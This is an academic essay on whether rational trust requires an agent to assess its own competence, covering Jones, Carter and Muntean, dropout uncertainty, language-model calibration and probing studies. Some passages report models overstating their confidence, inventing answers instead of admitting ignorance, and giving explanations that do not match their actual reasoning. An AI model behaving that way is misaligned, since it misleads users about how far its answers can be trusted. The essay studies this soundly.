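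Rich trustworthiness requires A to signal correctly what A can do, so A has to be good at judging A's own competence. Otherwise A will advertise skills that A lacks or hide ones that A has. A plumber who says, "I can fix the sink, but get someone else for the boiler," has this ability. Jones adds that richly trustworthy people point out misplaced trust and invite the other person to withdraw it.

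Alfano and Huijts explain her reasons in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*. Without signals, people who need help must guess whom to trust or manage alone, while those who deserve trust miss out on the respect and resources that come with it. These are good reasons for wanting agents to know their limits, but they don't show that it is irrational to trust an agent who doesn't. A plumber with basic trustworthiness who never mentions his limits can still fix the sink. If H has learned from her neighbours that he is good with sinks, she doesn't need a signal from him.

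Jones's requirement is also broader than Muntean's because it concerns areas of competence rather than single answers. An agent that says, "I am good in clear weather and poor in fog," gives H the kind of signal Jones describes, and H can use it whenever she can see the fog. If only the agent's own signals reveal the bad conditions, she needs an agent that reports its confidence in each answer.

Jones doesn't think words are enough. Baier had observed that most of us can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will, since we either trust the speaker already or need a reason to. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, people signal mainly through what they do, for instance by helping with something small before anyone has asked. An agent who knows his limits may still hide them if admitting them would lose him the job, and then his self-knowledge is useful to him but not to H. Basic trustworthiness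 partly guards against this, because someone who treats H's dependence as a compelling reason will want to warn her. Neither account that Muntean compares includes such a condition.

Carter applies Jones's idea to trusters, who also do better if they know which kinds of people and tasks they judge well. Alfano and Huijts define a matching disposition, rich trustingness. A richly trusting person can signal when she is willing to depend on someone. If investors do this, for example, an entrepreneur can find them without asking everyone. A person with no reputation can begin by trusting others with small things, which shows that she is willing to trust and lets her learn something about them.

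The assessment can also come from a third party. Jones notes that certification boards and friends can help people see their own competence accurately. Alfano and Huijts describe how trust can pass along a chain. If H trusts a doctor, and the doctor trusts a certain surgeon, H has some reason to trust the surgeon, because people who are competent in a field tend to be better than average at judging others in it. But a certificate or recommendation doesn't change from case to case, so H can use it to choose a surgeon but not to work out which of his diagnoses to doubt.

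In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Carter complains that philosophers have studied trust as something people do but trustworthiness only as a trait. He thinks the agent's response to trust is also a performance and can be judged by the same standards. Suppose A tries to repay a loan from H, but a computer glitch sends the money towards the wrong account and a second glitch redirects it to the right one. A's repayment is competent and successful but not apt, like Pazzi's trust. If A tries to send the money to the wrong account and pays H by mistake, the repayment is successful but not competent.

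Carter holds that cooperation works as it should when both sides perform aptly. It falls short if H trusts foolishly in a village of tricksters and happens to pick the one honest person there, even if that person then behaves well. In reply to an objection, he allows for a higher standard on which both performances are *fully* apt. An agent who met this standard would be guided by a competent assessment of how likely it was to do what H asked.

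This comes close to what Muntean attributed to Carter's 2019 paper, but it is not a condition on rational trust, because Carter thinks cooperation can work well without it. It also adds the agent's self-assessment to the truster's rather than replacing it. *A Telic Theory of Trust* (Carter 2024) extends the same approach to distrust, which people can also do well or badly.

### Could an informed truster do the assessing?

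One of the main sources for the metacognitive account also raises a problem for it. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, judging one's own answer is "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor". If so, H could rate A's answer herself. She would need her own view of the question, A's answer and an idea of how reliable A generally is, but A would not have to assess anything.

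H might even notice A's errors better than A does. Fleming and Daw expect the noise in two people's signals to be less closely related than the noise in two signals within one person. In their model, H's signal is therefore less likely to repeat A's mistakes, which should help her notice them. Similarly, a friend who proofreads a draft often finds mistakes that its author missed. A may also have good reasons to sound surer than it is, and H has no reason to flatter it.

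The agent's knowledge of its own answer gives it no advantage over H. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which people were better at judging their own performance when they had information about what they had just done, but H can also see what A did. Fleming and Daw mention evidence that people also judge someone's confidence from how they move, so H can pick up some of A's doubt even if A never reports it.

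How much this helps H depends on how accurately she can judge for herself. Suppose that A has a sigma of 1 and that H can make an independent observation with a sigma of 1.5. Acting on a right answer gains £1 and acting on a wrong one loses £9, so H acts on an answer only if it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being right. When she has A's answer, she considers acting only on that one.

| What H has to go on | H's average result per question |
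|---|---|
| A's answer | 0p, because she never relies on it |
| Her own look | 7p |
| A's answer and her own look | 30p |
| A's answer and A's confidence | 30p |
| A's answer, A's confidence and her own look | 45p |

In this example, H's look helps her about as much as A's self-assessment does, even though she sees less clearly than A. The challenge therefore refutes the claim that rational trust always requires the agent to assess itself. But H does best with both, because her noise is independent of A's and each assessment catches some errors that the other misses. If she stood in the same fog and saw what A saw, her look would add less.

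Looking for herself also takes H more work, because she has to examine every question, and people often trust someone precisely so that they don't have to. Hearing how sure A is takes her only a moment.

### What only the agent may have

H often can't check the case herself. A patient can't read her own scan, and someone who phones a garage about a strange noise can't see under the bonnet. H then has only A's answer and record to go on, so she must give every answer the same 84 per cent chance of being right. Any information that separates the good answers from the bad ones is in A's signals.

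This depends on where the information is, which can change. The researchers who predicted from a rat's neurons whether its choice was correct assessed the choice from outside, using the rat's own signals. Anyone with such access to A, and enough past cases to learn what the signals mean, could do without A's assessment of itself. Few trusters are in that position with a surgeon or a mechanic.

The agent may also be the only one who can act on the assessment in time. A surgeon who sees something unexpected halfway through an operation can stop, look again or call a colleague. The patient who trusted him is unconscious, so even perfect knowledge of his reliability would not help her then. Fleming and Daw list several decisions that an estimate of one's own success can inform, including whether to correct the last step, go on to the next one, or stop and think.

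The benefit grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has five left-or-right decisions and fails if any of them is wrong. An agent with a sigma of 1 that looks once at each step completes the task 42 per cent of the time. If it takes a second look whenever its confidence is below 90 per cent, it looks twice on about half the steps and completes the task 65 per cent of the time. H could order the same number of second looks without seeing A's signals, but she would have to choose the steps at random, and A would then succeed only about 54 per cent of the time. She could also order a second look at every step, which would do very slightly better than A's own choices but take nearly twice as many extra looks.

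H benefits from these second looks even if she never hears about them, just as she would from a filter inside A. She needs A to *tell* her something only when she has to make a decision herself, such as whether to use an answer, pay for another opinion or send the help that A has asked for.

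## Can an artificial agent meet the metacognitive requirement?

Engineers can build warnings and second looks into a machine, so an artificial agent might help H as much as a surgeon who knows when to stop. Muntean tests his account on machine-learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Under his resulting definition, Artificial-Trust, H's trust in such an agent is rational when the agent's design includes "a certain number of high-level mechanisms", such as model uncertainty, data uncertainty and protection against overfitting.

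### Three mechanisms and dropout

In machine learning, data uncertainty usually means doubt that comes from noise in the observations. Model uncertainty is doubt about the model itself, which has learned from a limited number of examples. Suppose that in the left-or-right case A's sensor shifts every signal by the same unknown amount, and A estimates the shift from practice readings of objects whose direction it already knows. Sigma is 1, and A receives a signal that equals 1 after A subtracts its estimate of the shift. A should give "right" a probability of 0.73 after one practice reading, 0.83 after four, and 0.88 after a hundred. Further practice would hardly change that last figure, because almost all the remaining doubt comes from noise.

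In Muntean's own usage, model uncertainty is an algorithm's ability to correct itself, and data uncertainty is its ability to select reliable data and discard the rest. An agent could have the doubt without either ability, for example if it calculated the 0.73 and did nothing about it.

A large neural network can overfit, which means it memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Dropout, a common protection against this, switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the network can't depend on any one of them.

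Engineers normally turn all the units back on when training ends. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed switching units off at random after training as well, and running the network many times on the same input. Each run then uses a slightly different network. They argued that this approximates Bayesian inference about the network's connection strengths, so the disagreement between runs estimates model uncertainty. If T runs give the probabilities p₁ to p_T, their average and variance are

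m = (1/T) Σ p_t

v = (1/T) Σ (p_t − m)²

The table shows how five runs might judge whether each of two scans contains a tumour.

| | Probability of a tumour in each run | Average | Standard deviation (√v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Second scan | 0.60, 0.95, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

A doctor who saw only the averages would treat the scans alike, although the network's answer for the second depends much more on which units happen to be on. Muntean calls this kind of output a "confidence readout". He also says dropout traces the path by which the model corrects itself, but the sampling happens after training and does not correct the model.

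### Does Artificial-Trust require self-assessment?

Protection against overfitting makes an agent more accurate on new cases, which is already a reason to trust it on the accuracy account, but it doesn't help the agent tell which of its answers are wrong. A student who learns the subject instead of memorizing past papers will get a better mark, but she may not know which questions she got wrong. Similarly, using dropout only during training makes a network more accurate without helping it identify its errors.

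Dropout sampling produces an estimate of reliability, but the agent may not have it. Suppose a hospital engineer runs the network a hundred times on a scan and calculates the spread of its outputs. She learns that the answer is unreliable, but the network never receives the result. In Muntean's terms, information that was in the system is now for the engineer.

The engineer could add a rule that replaces the answer with "unable to classify" whenever the spread is too large, which is the output Muntean wants from an agent with low confidence. The network and the rule would then together assess themselves, in the same modest sense as a network with a second network that bets on its answers. Whether *the agent* assesses itself depends on whether we count the rule as part of it. A patient has no reason to care, since she gets the same warning if the engineer does the calculation by hand.

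The definition also doesn't require the mechanisms to work. If the training scans from one hospital all carried the wrong label, every thinned version of the network would learn the same mistake, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look certain. The agent would still meet the definition because it has all three mechanisms. An agent that learned to assess its own reliability informatively during training, without anyone designing it to, would not meet the definition. The original requirement, that A's self-assessment be informative, is better than this list of mechanisms.

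Muntean sketches one more definition, Moral-Confidence-Trust, for agents that also assess whether an action is right. It adds an internal variable, X_eth, and makes trust rational when

P(a = w, a, M, θ, X_act) ≤ P(a = w | a, M, θ, X_eth, X_act, X_conf)

The right-hand side is still the probability that the answer matches the world. Muntean suggests treating X_eth as uncorrelated with X_act, to respect the difference between what is and what ought to be. But a variable unrelated to A's evidence about the world would normally leave that probability unchanged, however good A's moral judgement was. An agent that gives a stalker his victim's correct address still satisfies a = w. A moral requirement would need its own measure of success, which this formula lacks.

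### Does stated confidence track correctness?

Most research on machine self-assessment now concerns language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. These models can state their confidence in words or numbers. Researchers can also infer a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible tokens, or from how often it repeats an answer when asked the same question again. In one method, researchers ask the model whether an answer it has given is true, and use the probability it assigns to the token "true" as its confidence. The model then takes its own answer as input, much like Fleming and Daw's second-order agent.

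*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews this work and finds mixed conclusions. Some researchers think models lack essential metacognition, while others report that models can separate the problems they will solve from those they won't. Two of the review's examples show the size of the effect. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures discrimination, and 0.5 is chance. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

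| Model and task | Source of the confidence | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions | Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, short trivia answers | Stated in words, after extra training | 0.83 | 0.07 |

The rows differ in both task and model, so the table doesn't show how much the extra training helped. Both models are also well behind current ones. But the confidence in each row was informative. For comparison, an ideal first-order agent with a sigma of 1 in the left-or-right case has an AUC of about 0.80. If the metacognitive account requires only an informative self-assessment, models of this kind met that requirement on these tasks.

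Without extra training, models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence, as people are. Token probabilities track accuracy better than stated confidence does, so a user who reads only the answer misses information that the model has already computed and that a developer could show her.

Training can improve both calibration and discrimination, but the gains only partly carry over to new subjects. Steyvers and Peters describe models that learned to rate their confidence in single answers but got no better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on the comparisons didn't improve the ratings either. A person with a general sense of her own reliability could use it for both tasks, but the models seem to have learned a skill tied to one format. Their confidence can still be useful to H if she asks for it in that format.

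### Could an outside observer know as much?

If H could predict A's mistakes as well without A's help, she wouldn't need A to assess itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this on three language models of similar size, using questions about facts and mathematics. They recorded each model's hidden states, the patterns of activity inside the network, as it read a question, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those states whether the model would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained other probes to predict the same model's success from a different model's hidden states as it read the same question.

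On the full set of questions, a model's own states were hardly more informative than another model's, partly because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so one model's result could usually be predicted from the other's.

The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success better than the other model's states did in all nine comparisons, by about 5 per cent. On maths questions, its own states still had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that whether a model can retrieve a fact depends on its own memory, whereas another model's states apparently reflect the difficulty of a maths problem just as well.

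This selection puts the outside observer at a disadvantage, because any sign that the second model will succeed is now misleading. The 5 per cent is therefore good evidence that models carry some information about themselves that others lack, but H would gain less than that on ordinary questions, where she could get nearly as good a warning from a second model. The probes were also the researchers' tools, so their success shows that the information was inside the model, but not whether the model used it.

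*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for hidden states recorded before a model has stated an answer. Among 412 responses that had reached no answer after 48 tokens, a probe on the hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple surface features of the text and 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies. But a second language model, trained to read the visible text, predicted success across questions about as well as the hidden states did. These estimates are rough because only 45 of the 412 responses were incorrect.

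Other researchers have tested what models can report about themselves. Steyvers and Peters describe a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. In another study, models that had learned to prefer risky choices could describe this preference, although nothing in their training described it. According to Ashuach and colleagues, however, the advantage Binder's group found was often limited to simple settings and didn't reliably extend to unfamiliar tasks. It was also an advantage in predicting behaviour, and a model could predict its own answer perfectly without knowing whether that answer was right.

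### Right answers that a model doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models hold facts that they don't express. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score, computed from the model, ranks right answers above wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

If a question has two acceptable wordings of the right answer and three plausible wrong answers, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. A score that ranks the right answer higher in five of them gives a K of 0.83. The researchers compared what they call external scores, which are based on the model's output probabilities, with an internal score from a probe on its hidden states. Knowledge counts as hidden if the internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

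The researchers put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person's spouse was or who wrote a book, to three models and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40 per cent on average, though the gap was 57 per cent for one model and 14 per cent for another. For 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list.

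This resembles having a name on the tip of one's tongue, since the model's internal activity distinguishes the right answer when someone supplies it. It also limits what H can achieve by asking repeatedly. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved results by 12 per cent over the model's default answer, but Gekhman and colleagues estimate that a further 40 per cent improvement was out of reach because the right answers were never sampled.

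Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a much shallower kind of hidden knowledge. They gave a small model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions followed, and a single change of meaning had made the other half invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time.

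A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for logical structures that were not in the probe's training set. The AUC was still about 0.90 when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one, so the probe wasn't relying on vocabulary alone. But most of this separation could be recovered without the hidden states, because the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.89. That difference was higher for valid conclusions, as it should be, but "yes" always scored above "no", even when the conclusion was invalid.

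The left-or-right case can reproduce this failure. An agent with a sigma of 1 that answers "right" whenever its signal is above −6, instead of above zero, will almost never answer "left" and will be correct half the time. Anyone who could see its signals and move the cut-off to zero would be correct 84 per cent of the time. Villuri and colleagues made the same kind of repair by adjusting one number, fitted on other problems, and raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82 per cent, mainly because the examples moved the cut-off.

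In larger models, the output scores missed less of what the probe could detect. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores. This model failed in a different way. Of its 1,200 free-form replies, 113 contained neither "yes" nor "no", and its accuracy was 85 per cent. Applying a fitted cut-off to its output scores raised accuracy to 94 per cent. On a task that involved following long paths through a grid, neither the probe nor the output scores did much better than chance, so there was almost no information to recover.

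Villuri and colleagues also warn about experiments in which models write free answers, as in Gekhman's. In their own such tests, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Gekhman's group compared its probe with several output-based scores, which makes its result harder to dismiss, but a probe can still succeed partly by learning what right answers look like.

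### Is this knowledge in the system but not for it?

These models are the closest modern counterpart to the networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had in mind. In both cases, the network contains information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but its output doesn't reflect that information. The likeness is strongest for the facts that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts, because ordinary questioning couldn't make the model use them.

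It is weaker for the model that always answered "yes". Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that training entangles knowledge so much that other processes can't use the parts. But this model's output scores already reflected the verdict, and a few examples in the prompt were enough for the model to act on it. Its knowledge was closer to that of a student who knows the material but ticks "true" for every question because he has misunderstood the form.

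There are two further differences. First, Karmiloff-Smith's children reorganise their knowledge by themselves, whereas a researcher trains the probe and reads the result. Second, most of what the models failed to express was information about the world, such as who wrote a book. Expressing it would make their answers more accurate, which is an improvement under the accuracy account too.

Calling any of this knowledge is also controversial. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state helps to cause all the behaviour that fits the rule. The system doesn't need to be able to state or examine the rule, so tacit knowledge is a good candidate for knowledge *in* a system. Someone who denies that machines know anything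 can replace "knowledge" with "information" in this section without changing any of the experimental results.

### How users read a model's confidence

An informative self-assessment is useless to H if it doesn't reach her or if other cues override it. Steyvers and Peters report that language models seldom express uncertainty in their answers. One likely cause is training on human preferences, since people tend to prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are more accurate. Users also interpret longer answers as more confident, even when the model's internal confidence is the same. People without expertise in a subject are worse at judging who knows it, so they may be the most easily misled.

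H can reasonably treat a colleague's pause before answering as a clue, since hesitation in people is often informative, but a model's response time need not mean the same thing. A user who interprets a language model as she would a person may therefore respond to cues that carry no information and overlook the token probabilities, which are informative.

*Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024), by the philosophers Dorsch and Deroy, cites two experiments on showing people a system's confidence. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, this helped people judge when to rely on the system. In the other, by Rechkemmer and Yin, confidence scores influenced whether people believed a system's predictions, provided that the scores matched its performance.

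### Reliability scores instead of moral trust

Dorsch and Deroy think that developers should publish such scores and stop trying to build "trustworthy AI". They hold that trusting someone morally means expecting her to do the right thing for the right reasons, which requires her to feel or understand moral norms. Present machines can't do either, so calling a machine trustworthy encourages people to treat it as something it isn't.

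They add that moral understanding wouldn't solve the user's problem. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare workers decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment. It combines hundreds of data points into a score that predicts how likely the family is to be involved with child welfare services in the long run. Above a certain score, an investigation is mandatory, and below it the worker decides. Even if a morally perfect person produced the scores, the worker still wouldn't know which ones were accurate. Moral trust is most useful where there is no track record, as when a man lets his partner, who has never cut hair, try cutting his, but a tool that developers have tested against known outcomes has a track record.

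Dorsch and Deroy therefore propose giving the worker a second score, which measures how reliable the first one is, with an explanation of what would have changed it. They call machines with this ability "quasi-metacognitive", because monitoring and adjusting one's own performance resembles the procedural metacognition that Proust describes in animals and children.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that self-assessment must bring moral trust with it. But the proposal runs together two kinds of score. Dorsch and Deroy equate a model's confidence with its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct (precision) with the share of actual positives that it finds (recall):

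F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a tool flags 100 families, 80 of them correctly, and misses 20 others it should have flagged. Its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.8. The F1 score gives the worker what the accuracy account requires, but it describes the tool's overall record and is the same for every family, so it can't help her decide which families' scores to doubt.

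For their purpose, the second score has to vary from case to case. They mention that the tool's statistical method also yields a probability for each case, but the screening score already predicts how likely an outcome is. The worker lacks a measure of how firm that prediction is, such as the spread between dropout runs. Even this measure wouldn't reveal every problem. The tool raises its score as reports accumulate, including when parents in a custody battle repeatedly report each other. Every version of the model might give a similar score in such a case, though a worker who has heard about the custody battle can discount it.

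The worker doesn't have to check all of this herself. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2025) develops a theory in which justification is distributed across groups of people. If that is right, tests by the tool's developers or an outside auditor could justify the worker's reliance on the tool, even though neither she nor the tool could repeat them.

### Machines that monitor themselves

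Published scores are a useful guide to the next case only if it resembles earlier cases with known answers. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue that machines will need their own metacognition to handle problems that lack such precedents because the situation is new, the world keeps changing, or the goals conflict.

In their account, people solve hard problems with *object-level strategies*, such as rules of thumb, and manage these with *metacognitive strategies*, which they use to look for missing information, choose between conflicting rules, and check whether a result makes sense. One of their examples is Daphne, a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. The patient could not have learned from her excellent record that this case was an exception, so Daphne had to notice it herself.

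Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that language models have some rudimentary metacognitive abilities. In some experiments, models can monitor and control part of their internal activity, and on easier maths problems they can judge whether a step was a good one. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their abilities and the strength of their evidence. Their explanations of their reasoning often don't match the process that produced the answer.

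Training may not fix this by itself, because it usually rewards a model's outputs rather than the reasoning behind them. A model could learn to sound humble without learning when humility is appropriate. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding a model only when both its strategy and its answer are right. They also suggest adding separate modules that audit the model's reasoning, and checkpoints where the model stops and reconsiders if its confidence is too low.

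Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't test whether these designs would work on the problems that motivate them. The checkpoints might fail in just the new situations where the machine most needs to stop, because engineers would set the confidence threshold using past cases. If A has only encountered clear weather, it may not recognise that its signals in fog are unreliable. Daphne could recognise her exception partly because she knew something about her colleague and the patient, not only about her own record.

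Dorsch and Deroy's position is therefore more convincing for a screening tool with thousands of known outcomes, while Johnson's is more convincing for an agent that works alone on unfamiliar tasks. Even with such an agent, H needs evidence that it stops at the right moments. She could test this by giving it problems outside its training, including some it can't solve, and counting how often it stops, how often it carries on, and how often it stops when it would have been right.
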